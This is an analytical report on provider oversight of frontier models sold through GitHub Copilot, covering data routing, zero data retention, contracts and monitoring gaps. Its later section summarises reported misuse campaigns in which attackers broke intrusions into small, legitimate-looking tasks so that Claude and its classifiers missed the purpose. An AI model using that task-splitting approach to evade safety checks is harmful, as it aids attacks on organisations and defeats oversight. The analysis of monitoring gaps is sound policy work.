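# Frontier AI models on third-party coding platforms: GitHub Copilot and the limits of provider oversight

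## How a developer's request reaches a frontier model

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant made by GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. It completes code as a developer types, answers questions in a chat window and can work through longer tasks with little supervision. Most of the large language models behind it come from other companies. A developer with one Copilot subscription can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without an account at any of the three. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, offers other companies' models in much the same way.

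Copilot's models include frontier models, the most capable on the market. GitHub (2026) added GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on 4 September 2026. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that Copilot had 50 million users. Many of them must have free accounts, since Bacudo (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot surges as Agent HQ targets AI ecosystem* that Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January, 75% more than a year earlier.

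Companies that develop AI models set the rules for using them and are responsible for their safety. But when they sell a model through a platform, the platform holds the customer's name, the contract and most of the usage records.

### The four parties

A request on Copilot involves up to four parties. The *end user* is the developer who types the request, or whose agent sends it. The *platform*, in this case Copilot, is a coding product that offers other companies' models to developers under its own account and contract. The *model provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the model and sets its usage rules. The *cloud host* is the company whose servers run the model for a given request, and it may be the provider, the platform's owner or a third company. Some firms have several of these roles. Microsoft owns the platform, runs the Azure cloud that serves many of Copilot's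 models, and develops its own coding model.

A provider's *usage policy* lists the forbidden and restricted uses of its models and binds customers by contract. *Provider oversight* is the provider's ability to see how people use its model, detect misuse or misbehaviour, and act on it. The routine part of this oversight is *abuse monitoring*, in which automated systems or employees check requests and responses for breaches of the usage policy. *Safety classifiers*, automated systems that score a request or response for signs of harmful use, do much of this checking. A classifier can score a single request while the model is still answering it. Some misuse looks harmless when each request is checked alone. Finding it requires *cross-request detection*, the search for patterns over time or across accounts, which depends on stored data and a way to tell which requests belong together.

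Under a *zero data retention* (ZDR) agreement, the company that processes a request does not store the prompt or the response afterwards. This appeals to businesses because prompts to a coding assistant contain their source code. GitHub has ZDR agreements with most of its suppliers. Some terms also cover monitoring. In mid-2025, GitHub stated that, for Claude models on Google Cloud, it was "not subject to prompt logging for abuse monitoring". GitHub has since removed that sentence from its hosting documentation without replacing it, so the current terms for Claude on Google's servers are not public there.

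### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks Copilot Chat why a test keeps failing. The question alone would be of little use to a model, so Copilot adds context to the prompt. This work begins on the developer's machine, where the editor indexes the project, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat Explained* (2025). The added context includes the repository name, the developer's open files and the earlier conversation, according to GitHub's *Application card*, an official description of Copilot Chat and its limitations. Copilot can also draw on code stored on GitHub and, if an administrator allows it, Bing search results.

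An organisation can use content exclusions to keep sensitive files out of the prompt. The Copilot app and command-line tool began applying these exclusions only around the start of September 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The model provider has seen nothing at this stage, and later it can see only the parts of the project that Copilot included in the prompt.

According to GitHub, the models available to a developer depend on the plan, the client program and any restrictions set by an employer, so GitHub must next link the request to an account. It therefore knows the account and, under a company subscription, the employer. For enterprises that confine their Copilot traffic to the United States or the European Union, GitHub issues authentication tokens that work only with servers in that region.

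How much of this reaches the provider is mostly undocumented. GitHub discloses that it sends "prompts and metadata" to Google Cloud for Gemini models, but not what the metadata contains. Its hosting documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models does not specify whether requests include even a pseudonymous code for the individual developer. If they don't, OpenAI sees GitHub as a single very large customer and has no direct way to tell whether two suspicious requests came from the same person.

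The developer then picks a model from a menu or leaves the choice to Copilot. The model determines the provider and narrows the possible cloud hosts.

Before the prompt reaches the model, it passes through a proxy, an intermediate server that GitHub runs in its own part of Azure. GitHub said in 2024 that it tests prompts here for toxic language, relevance and hacking attempts. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*, a training page, also mentions a filter for personal data such as names and addresses. At this stage GitHub can see the prompt and knows whose it is, while the model's provider still has neither the prompt nor the user's identity.

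GitHub's descriptions of its content filters are hard to reconcile. In the hosting documentation, GitHub states that all requests to OpenAI's models and all responses from them pass through the filters, but in the application card it says only that "At times, GitHub Copilot Chat may include a content filtering system". One filter compares suggestions with publicly available code and can block a match or attach the source and licence. This guards against copying and has little to do with misuse. The other filter looks for "harmful or offensive content", which would cover abusive language, but it is unclear how the filter treats an attack tool that reads like ordinary code. For its agents, GitHub widens the definition to include insecure content. In the hosting documentation, GitHub does not give thresholds or error rates, or say whether it informs a provider when it blocks a prompt.

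The proxy forwards the prompt to a cloud host, where the model computes an answer. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the model can only process readable text, so the host's machines hold the full prompt and answer during the computation. A provider that runs the servers itself can apply its own safety classifiers at this point. Outsiders also cannot look up which classifiers run on which host. GitHub's hosting documentation mentions a provider's classifiers only for Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which are an exception to Copilot's zero data retention (ZDR) terms.

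The answer returns through GitHub and is filtered a second time. According to Microsoft's training text, a toxicity filter removes harmful output, and the proxy then checks the code for quality and security. The order is uncertain, because the diagram on the training page puts the proxy first, as Wang (2024) pointed out in *Github copilot outbound flow clarification*, a user's question on a Microsoft forum. The editor then formats and displays the answer, and the developer can check which model generated it.

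GitHub's data retention depends on the type of customer. In an older version of its Trust Center, a page on security and privacy, GitHub said that prompts from business customers stayed in volatile memory and that the proxy destroyed the context of a request once it had passed on the response. It stored "user engagement data" for 24 months. GitHub may use individual subscribers' prompts, code snippets and Copilot suggestions to train AI models unless they opt out. For these users, GitHub may hold content that the model provider has agreed not to keep.

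The provider cannot see what the developer does with the answer. OpenAI does not learn from a chat response whether the code ever ran, or against whose computer. But a *coding agent* is a model in a software loop that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps, and the results of each step feed into the next prompt. The model's host therefore receives a record of what the agent has done so far, though under ZDR it stores none of it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that agents now open more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) on GitHub (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). That figure covers every company's agents, not just Copilot.

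### Where the models run

The table follows the hosting documentation of GitHub as it stood in September 2026.

| Model provider | Models on Copilot | Cloud host | Data terms that GitHub publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ten, from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI; GitHub's Azure infrastructure | ZDR agreement; no training on business data |
| Anthropic | Nine Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic; Google Cloud | ZDR agreement with Anthropic, except for Fable models and some preview features; Amazon does not store or log prompts |
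| Google | Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud | No training on prompts or responses; no retention term |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | xAI | ZDR; no logging, no access for xAI staff |
| Microsoft | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Azure, in GitHub's tenant | Azure's general terms for such models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 Code | Azure, under GitHub and Microsoft | ZDR agreement with the host; nothing goes to Moonshot |
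| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Fireworks AI | ZDR agreement with the host; nothing goes to Moonshot |

Copilot's list of models changes from month to month. GitHub offered an xAI model in April, listed none in July, and had two by September. GitHub (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 arrived later that month. The hosts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft models, however, did not change between July and September.

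GitHub names three hosts for Claude but does not document how it divides requests among them, and that division determines what Anthropic can see. Amazon promises not to distribute prompts and completions to third parties, which on a plain reading includes Anthropic. When Anthropic hosts the model itself, the prompt passes through its systems, and its classifiers could score it even if Anthropic retains nothing afterwards. The same question sent twice might therefore pass through Anthropic's systems only once, though the developer sees "Claude" both times.

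The terms also differ in how much oversight they allow a provider that runs its own servers. xAI has committed not to log content for any purpose, including human review, and not to retain it even as metadata. This rules out cross-request detection on the content of Copilot requests. Google's published commitment covers only training, so GitHub's customers cannot tell from this documentation whether Google keeps Gemini prompts for abuse monitoring.

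Prompt caching also slightly complicates zero data retention. GitHub uses it with Claude and Gemini, and the host briefly keeps the work it has already done on the start of a prompt to avoid repeating it. The table leaves out inline suggestions, the completions that appear as a developer types. The models that produce these run on Azure for business plans and on Fireworks AI, an independent hosting company, for Free and Student users.

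### When Copilot picks the model

Until 24 June 2026, users of Copilot's free plans could choose a model by name. GitHub then made automatic selection "the default and only model selection experience" on those plans (*Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). Paying customers can still choose, but GitHub gives them a 10% discount on model costs if they let Copilot decide.

The mechanism, called Auto, combines two systems, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. One tracks which models are available and running well, and the other estimates how difficult the task is, so that simple work goes to fast, cheap models and harder work to more expensive ones. The difficulty estimate is generally available in Visual Studio Code, but in several other editors Auto selects models based only on availability and reliability. Auto tends to keep the same model through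 a session because GitHub found that switching midway raised costs without improving the results much. It also leaves out models that a customer's plan or administrator excludes.

Auto mode chooses among models from competing companies. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI, as examples. A student's question may go to either firm depending on how busy the servers are, and only the firm that receives it has any chance to oversee it. Techzine's *GitHub removes model selection in free Copilot* points out that the user can still find out afterwards which model replied, but the provider has no such overview. Someone who spreads a harmful project over a week of sessions may send part of it to OpenAI and part to Anthropic without trying to hide it, and only GitHub can reconstruct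 the sequence.

GitHub has since begun to divide single tasks among models. Its *Project HydraFusion*, a research preview from September 2026, chooses among three workflows. In the first, one model does the whole task. In the second, a cheaper model writes a draft, and a stronger one takes over if the draft fails a quality check. In the third, one model writes a draft, a critic from a different model family reviews it without being able to change any files, and the first model revises it once. The developer receives a single answer, but GitHub's software records the role, outcome, cost and latency of every step. No single provider could compile that log from its own share of the work. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* records Nadella's October announcement that Copilot Fusion, which also coordinates several models on software tasks, was broadly available.

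Customers who want a direct relationship with the provider can *bring their own key*, which means using Copilot's interface with an access key obtained under their own contract with the provider. The provider then knows who its customer is, and its own retention rules may apply, but it may still not see every step. GitHub says that in agent mode the customer's chosen model handles the main conversation, but some actions, such as applying code changes, may run on Copilot's built-in models, and those requests do not go through the customer's provider. Responses also still pass through GitHub, which may filter them.

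### Kimi K2.7 Code: a model without its provider

Requests to one Copilot model bypass its provider completely. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights (numerical parameters) of Kimi K2.7 Code, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. On 1 July, GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot as the first open-weight model in the menu. The model runs on Azure, and Moonshot receives neither prompts nor responses. Moonshot cannot monitor this use or suspend an account, and it would have no evidence to examine if something went wrong.

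In July GitHub attached an unusual warning to Kimi K2.7 Code, writing that the model "may be less aligned than other Copilot models", meaning less reliable in behaving as people intend, and that it carried an elevated risk of producing harmful content. By September GitHub had kept the statement about alignment but described the elevated risk as one of "geographic bias" instead. GitHub does not explain the change in the September version. In both versions it advises customers to read the model card, a technical description of the model, and to run their own evaluations before enabling it. The model is off by default for Business and Enterprise plans, according to GitHub's *Kimi K2.7 now available for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026).

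Any remaining oversight falls to the platform and the model's host. For Kimi K2.7 Code, these are GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft. Kimi K3, which GitHub (2026) added in August, runs on Fireworks AI, so an outside firm shares oversight with GitHub. Both hosts operate under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so GitHub's filters and account records are the main safeguard.

Oversight by GitHub need not be worse than oversight by a model provider. GitHub knows who its users are, sees all their requests whichever model they use, and can close their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this when they receive an anonymous request from Copilot. However, GitHub can only restrict access to its own service. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026) announced the same model on Cloudflare's servers on 12 June, nearly three weeks before it appeared on Copilot,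 and a developer banned by GitHub can open an account there.

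## 2021 to 2025: several model suppliers, and contracts that divide responsibility

GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021. It ran on a single model, Codex, which OpenAI had made by training a version of GPT-3 on public code. GitHub did some oversight itself from the start. In October 2021, its page about Copilot's telemetry (the usage data that the editor sends back) listed detecting abuse among the reasons for collecting the data. OpenAI was the only supplier, but it did not necessarily run the servers. In May 2024, GitHub still described Copilot as sending prompts to GitHub's own area of Azure.

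In October 2024 GitHub opened Copilot to OpenAI's competitors, beginning with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. By August 2025 Copilot offered thirteen models from the three companies, and GitHub listed the cloud hosts for each model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran only on Amazon's servers and Claude Opus 4.1 only on Anthropic's. Anthropic and Google hosted Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Amazon, Anthropic and Google all hosted Sonnet 3.7. A developer who switched from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4.1 therefore sent prompts to Anthropic's servers instead of Amazon's, and Anthropic could see only the prompts sent after the switch. By April 2026 GitHub had stopped listing hosts for each Claude model and named the three hosts for Claude models as a group.

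When Copilot had one model supplier, a single monitoring rule could in principle have covered all of it. Once it had several, the rules that applied to a developer depended on the chosen model and sometimes on which host had capacity.

The providers also cannot easily pool what they see. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer's prompts and responses are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them. If Anthropic noticed part of a suspicious project in its Copilot traffic, it could not simply send the prompts to OpenAI and ask for the rest. It could ask GitHub, or disclose the material if a law or court order required it.

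Competition probably also made it harder for providers to insist on monitoring. A provider that demanded to keep logs would have been listed in the same menu as competitors that kept none, and a developer can switch models in seconds.

### The contract chain

Up to four kinds of contract apply to a Copilot request. They link the provider to the platform, the provider to the cloud host, the host to the platform, and the platform to the user. The user usually has no contract with the provider. xAI states that its terms for companies that build its models into their own products create no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and the end users.

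The companies' contracts with one another are confidential, including GitHub's ZDR agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, its contracts with Google and Amazon, and the agreements under which those two companies host Claude. Outsiders can read each company's standard terms for business customers and GitHub's short descriptions of its own deals.

The standard terms are a reasonable guide to how the industry divides duties, but GitHub's own terms must differ somewhere. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Copilot competes directly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so GitHub almost certainly has either that approval or a separate contract. OpenAI's standard agreement bars both sides from making public statements about the contract without written permission, which may be one reason GitHub publishes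 so little.

OpenAI's standard contract with platforms is the Services Agreement. It replaced OpenAI's older terms on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In the May 2025 edition, OpenAI allows a customer to build its models into an application and offer it to end users. In return, the customer takes responsibility for what those users do. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a revised edition that took effect on 1 January 2026, so these details may have changed.

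The 2025 agreement gave OpenAI more room to act against misuse than its older *Business Terms* had. OpenAI could already use customer content to enforce its policies, and the new agreement also let it use that content to "prevent abuse". It could also keep abusive content after a contract ended, whereas the *Business Terms* had required it to delete everything within 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

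Much less is public about the contracts between providers and cloud hosts. Anthropic (2024) disclosed part of the arrangement in its March 2024 terms for customers who used Claude on Google's cloud. Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but no prompts or responses. Google Cloud now refers customers in its documentation to Anthropic's commercial terms or to another agreement with Anthropic. A platform that uses Claude through Google Cloud therefore has obligations to both companies.

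The host's own terms with the platform cover storage, abuse monitoring and suspension. GitHub's deals with Google and Amazon belong here.

The last link is between GitHub and its users. Business customers have a separate data protection agreement, while individuals accept GitHub's general terms. In April 2026 GitHub added a section on AI to the general terms and, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, promised not to give prompts or responses to outside model providers "for their own independent training". Because this promise is about training, it would not by itself prevent GitHub from showing OpenAI a suspicious prompt during an abuse investigation. GitHub also lists safety and security among its purposes for processing personal data.

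A provider's usage policy can reach developers only through this chain. Some platforms pass the policy on directly. For example, Databricks, a data and AI company, includes OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its own documentation, with the warning that people who break the rules may lose access.

### Who carries each duty

The table shows how the standard terms divide six duties. The data protection terms are those of OpenAI (2025), in force since January 2026.

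| Duty | Who carries it | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the usage policy | The platform, for its users; the provider, against the platform | OpenAI: the customer "will not permit End Users to" break its policies |
| Screening content | The provider and the host may do it; the platform chooses its own filters | OpenAI may use content to "prevent abuse"; Google Cloud uses "automated safety classifiers" |
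| Identifying users | The platform; the provider checks only the platform | Anthropic may "verify Customer's identity and use of the Services" |
| Reporting incidents | The provider reports data breaches; the platform reports compromised accounts | OpenAI: "without undue delay"; Anthropic: the customer "will promptly notify" |
| Suspending accounts | The platform, for a single user; the provider can suspend the platform | OpenAI "may request that Customer suspend or terminate" a user's account |
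| Indemnity | The provider, for intellectual property claims; the platform, for misuse | Anthropic: "Customer will defend Anthropic" |

The platform's responsibility for its users is strict. OpenAI makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people who use the customer's application, and Anthropic's wording is nearly the same. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud required only "reasonable efforts" to keep users within the policy. A platform with a sensible screening programme could have met that standard even if it missed an abuser, but the stricter wording would still make it responsible for what the abuser did.

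Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's main terms specify which filters a platform must run or how many harmful requests they must catch. The clearest financial incentive to use filters concerns copyright. OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose this protection if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A platform that let users switch off a copying filter could therefore lose the protection. A platform with a weak malware filter would not lose it for that reason unless the filter was also relevant to the infringement.

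Customer checks under these contracts apply mostly to the platform. Anthropic can ask GitHub to prove its identity and explain how it uses Claude. Anthropic's main terms do not require GitHub to check each developer's identity or pass on a code for each developer, though GitHub's confidential contracts might.

The reporting duties also omit misuse by end users. OpenAI must tell customers about breaches of personal data, and customers must tell OpenAI about unauthorised access to their accounts. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main terms expressly require a platform to inform the provider if it catches a developer using a model to write ransomware. Anthropic can demand information if its request is reasonable, but it first needs some reason to suspect a problem. If it never sees or stores the prompts, that reason would usually have to come from outside the company.

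Notice of a data breach, by contrast, has a clear route to the user. Between 10 August and 23 September 2025, a bug in Google's proxy infrastructure sent some Copilot responses to the wrong users. It affected about 0.00092% (roughly one in 109,000) of the Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 responses that Google served to Copilot. Google published a security bulletin, and GitHub emailed the affected users details of their prompts.

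The provider's dependence on the platform is most obvious when it wants to suspend a user. Under its older terms, OpenAI could suspend an end user's access directly for repeated or material violations. Under the 2025 agreement, it first asks the customer to act and may close the user's account itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly. This works for an employee who has a ChatGPT account under a company contract, but Copilot developers reach the model through GitHub's application, so OpenAI has no account of theirs to close. If GitHub refused to act, OpenAI could only limit or suspend GitHub's own access, which could affect everyone who uses OpenAI's models on Copilot. Anthropic has a similar power and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. These are severe measures against one developer, so in practice the provider needs GitHub's cooperation.

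The indemnity clauses determine which company pays if a third party sues. Suppose a Copilot user attacks a hospital with code that an OpenAI model wrote, and the hospital sues OpenAI. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the platform must cover OpenAI's legal costs and damages if the claim relates to a breach of the agreement, the platform's application or its users' content. Both OpenAI and Anthropic normally cap liability at the fees from the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic's clause is somewhat narrower, covering claims about prompts and about use that breaks its policies or restrictions. It does not apply to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract caused the problem. These clauses only divide costs between the platform and the model supplier, and the hospital, which has no contract with either, can sue both.

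### How zero data retention moves a duty

According to its API documentation, OpenAI by default creates abuse-monitoring logs when customers use its models. The logs can contain prompts, responses and derived information, such as safety classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) set a 30-day maximum for API data and allowed only the legal exception.

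If a prompt on 20 March looks suspicious, a month of logs lets OpenAI compare it with the customer's requests from earlier in the month. OpenAI may not know which of the platform's users sent those requests.

Business customers can apply for either of two standard options that keep their content out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows OpenAI to store data that a feature needs, such as a conversation that an application will continue later. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also turns off storage on the main interfaces for generating text, and OpenAI ignores any request from a developer's software to save a response. Some features, including batch processing and file storage, do not qualify for ZDR and may still retain data.

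Customers need OpenAI's approval to use Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. As a condition, they "are responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies" and must comply with any legal duties to moderate and report content.

The Services Agreement already made the platform responsible for its users, so the legal change is smaller than the practical one. With default logging, OpenAI can check past requests itself, which gives the platform some backup if it misses an abuser. ZDR removes most of that backup and leaves the platform to find misuse after the fact.

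Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI can still use a classifier to score each prompt as the model answers it. Its documentation lists classifier results separately from customer content, so OpenAI might be able to keep a record that it flagged a request without keeping the request itself, although it does not confirm this. OpenAI makes an explicit exception for images. It scans them for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. It has since added other retention options for customers with ZDR.

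For Copilot, ZDR leaves the job to GitHub, which itself deletes much of the evidence. GitHub's product terms for Copilot, as ConductAtlas summarises them, exempt command-line tools, private fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own code) and some third-party extensions from this deletion. GitHub also keeps chat conversations from its website and mobile app, because the model needs earlier messages to give useful replies.

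So when a developer at a company uses Copilot in an editor, it is possible that neither OpenAI nor GitHub has the text a day later. GitHub would have to rely on its live filters and on engagement data, such as how often someone uses the product. Engagement data could reveal an account with an unusual number of requests, but it would be much less helpful against someone who builds a harmful tool from ordinary-looking pieces at an ordinary pace.

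### What GitHub agreed with each company

By August 2025, GitHub had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI that covered GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and o4-mini. These models all ran partly on Azure, and GitHub does not state whether the agreement covers Microsoft's servers as well as OpenAI's. According to a guide for life-science companies by IntuitionLabs, a vendor, Azure may keep OpenAI prompts for up to 30 days by default, and customers need Microsoft's approval for ZDR. GitHub is a Microsoft subsidiary, so it has probably arranged an exemption, but it has not published one.

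The agreement with Anthropic narrowed over time. In August 2025, GitHub described it without exceptions. By April 2026, it covered only generally available features, and Anthropic could retain data from some previews, including one that helps Claude search for the right software tool. Later that year, Anthropic also required data retention by default for its Fable models, as GitHub (2026) told customers.

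Other platforms made similar arrangements. GitLab, a GitHub competitor, has a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic for its own assistant and tells customers that Anthropic "currently does not store data for abuse monitoring".

GitHub's published terms with Google were different. In 2025, GitHub listed an exemption from prompt logging for Claude on Google's cloud, along with a promise not to train on the data. By April 2026, GitHub had removed both from the section on Claude. The exemption may have ended, or GitHub may have shortened the page.

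Google's general rules make the second explanation plausible. For its ordinary models, Google runs classifiers and logs prompts only if the classifiers detect suspicious activity. It may then keep those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Google therefore collects less than OpenAI, which by default logs use whether or not it looks suspicious, but Google can keep the prompts it logs three times as long. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract used instead of the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. GitHub very likely has such an agreement, given its size, but has not confirmed it.

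In August 2026 Google Cloud also let other customers apply for an exemption through a form. Its November description of ordinary monitoring does not include this option. Exemption from these logs is only part of ZDR. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers must take separate steps for each way the service retains data. Google applies stricter logging to models it classes as advanced AI, including Claude Fable.

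Google's exemption makes more sense for a customer such as a bank than for a coding platform. A bank with a Master Agreement knows its employees, can discipline them and has good reasons to keep their prompts private. A coding platform with the same contract passes on requests from millions of people whom it may know only by an email address. Google treats both customers the same way if the contract alone decides who is exempt.

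Amazon's promise not to store or log prompts is the simplest of these terms, and GitHub mentions no exception for suspected abuse. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic would therefore have stored prompts to examine after an incident.

### Why businesses want zero data retention

One reason companies want zero data retention (ZDR) is that developers' prompts can contain unreleased product code, passwords left in a configuration file, or an algorithm that gives the company an advantage over competitors. Trade secret law generally protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that leaves copies with an outside supplier for a month does not automatically lose that protection, but it has to make sure the supplier keeps them secure and may have to defend the supplier contract in court.

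OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools and also supply other software companies, so they may compete with their own customers. Both promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, but a customer cannot easily check what happens inside a provider's systems. OpenAI's data terms allow an audit at most once a year, at the customer's expense, and in some cases OpenAI can offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. If the provider deletes the data, the customer has less to take on trust.

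A provider may also have to keep data that it promised to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). For a company with sensitive code, this was a good practical argument for ZDR, since a court cannot order a provider to preserve a prompt that it no longer has.

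Regulation adds to the pressure to limit logging. European data protection law requires companies to process only the personal data they need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping logs that contain names or customer records. OpenAI also forbids customers to process protected health information on its services unless they have signed a separate healthcare agreement. To store data in Europe or any other region outside the United States, OpenAI's customers must first get approval for an alternative monitoring arrangement that reduces logging, such as ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring.

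These concerns affect sales. In a blog post about Copilot's security, Microsoft described developers at a conference who were cautious about AI coding agents, often because their employers worried about security and compliance. Copado, which sells software development tools, advertises that "Anthropic is not receiving any customer data" because Copado reaches Claude through Google's cloud with ZDR.

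Storing prompts also creates a security risk. Developers use coding assistants to find and fix vulnerabilities, so their prompts may describe flaws that attackers could still exploit. If a provider kept prompts from thousands of companies, an intruder who stole them could do more damage than many of the abusers the logs were meant to catch.

Many companies would accept OpenAI keeping their data for 30 days, because the period is short and OpenAI may use the data only for limited purposes. Those reasons are less persuasive for a defence contractor, a hospital or a bank, where one leaked prompt could be serious. These employers already know who their users are and can monitor their own staff, so I think the provider's log adds risk for them and may add little oversight.

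The argument is weaker for a platform as a whole. GitHub says its agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's models on Copilot, and doesn't mention a limit to business plans. An individual with a free account and no trade secrets therefore appears to get the same protection from OpenAI's logging as a bank.

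## 2025: misuse that shows only across many requests

Scanning a company's network for weak points is routine work for a security tester and an early step in many break-ins. The request can be worded the same way in both cases, so a classifier that receives only that request can't reliably distinguish them. Blocking too many of these requests drives away the people who defend networks, but blocking too few lets attackers get what they need in small, harmless-looking pieces. More context, such as the user's other requests that week, would often make the purpose clear.

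Anthropic gave detailed examples of this problem in two reports on the misuse of Claude, published in August and November 2025. Outsiders cannot check its account against the logs. The company also has an interest in how people read these cases, because it later used similar reasoning to justify a data retention rule.

### Campaigns on Anthropic's own products

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) begins with a case labelled GTG-2002, in which a criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 possible victims in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

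Anthropic's routine enforcement apparently missed this. In its entry on a different group, Anthropic says it found both groups through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning analysts looked for attackers without waiting for an automatic alert. It started building a classifier for this kind of activity, along with a second detection method, only afterwards, so that its standard systems would catch similar cases.

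The investigators used much more than single prompts. Anthropic published simulated versions of what they found, including a file of standing instructions with a false explanation for the work, summaries of what the criminal had stolen, and ransom notes written for particular victims. The investigators must also have linked sessions against different targets to the same person in order to count 17 organisations.

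The second group that Anthropic found by threat hunting was Chinese and had used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months. The targets appear to have included telecommunications companies and government databases. The group's requests covered 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers operate. A provider that deleted its logs after 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, would have had logs for only about one of the nine months when it noticed the campaign.

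In another case from the same report, almost all the prompts were harmless on their own. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic classed 61% of their activity as front-end development, 26% as programming and scripting, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as back-end work. A content classifier would have flagged little of this, because the fraud consisted of hiding who was doing the work. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and information other organisations shared privately.

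Anthropic sometimes caught malicious accounts without seeing any prompts. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group known for attacking software developers opened four accounts. The group used internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already linked to it, and Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts before anyone had typed a prompt. The group then abandoned the other two. This case is a challenge for supporters of longer prompt retention, because the easiest detection in the report relied on account data alone.

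Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) covers a single operation. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

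The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and Claude lacked the wider context that would have revealed the purpose. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. By then, some organisations had already been breached. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long detection took.

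Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It cites several patterns as evidence that the operation was mostly automated. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second. Claude read far more text than it wrote, which fits an agent sorting through stolen files better than one explaining things to a person. It also tracked its progress in sessions that spanned several days.

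Most of these signals are metadata. A provider that recorded the time and size of every request but kept no text might still notice that something was wrong. But it could hardly have identified the 30 targets or known whom to warn. The investigators needed the prompts and responses for that. If Anthropic had deleted these immediately, it could only have studied what the group did next.

### How much of this evidence would exist on Copilot

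GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both used Anthropic's own coding agent, and Anthropic banned the accounts itself. The reports show what a provider can do when it holds the customer accounts and the usage data. If either group had worked through Copilot, the same evidence would have been split between companies or lost.

| Evidence | Where it helped Anthropic | Who would have it on Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details and internet addresses | The North Korean accounts that it stopped before their first prompt | GitHub |
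| Request rates and volumes for one account | GTG-1002 | GitHub; the provider only if requests carry a code for each user |
| Prompts and responses over days or months | GTG-2002, GTG-1002 and the campaign in Vietnam | Under ZDR, not the provider; for business users in an editor, possibly nobody |
| Tips from other organisations | The North Korean programmers | Whoever receives them, though only GitHub can match a name or address to an account |

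GitHub could use the evidence in the first two rows to run its own threat hunting across every model on Copilot, but for most business use it would have no stored text to examine.

### Stolen and resold access

Account records are less useful when someone else is misusing an innocent customer's account. Software that uses a model through an API usually sends an access key with each request, and the host bills the key's owner. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.

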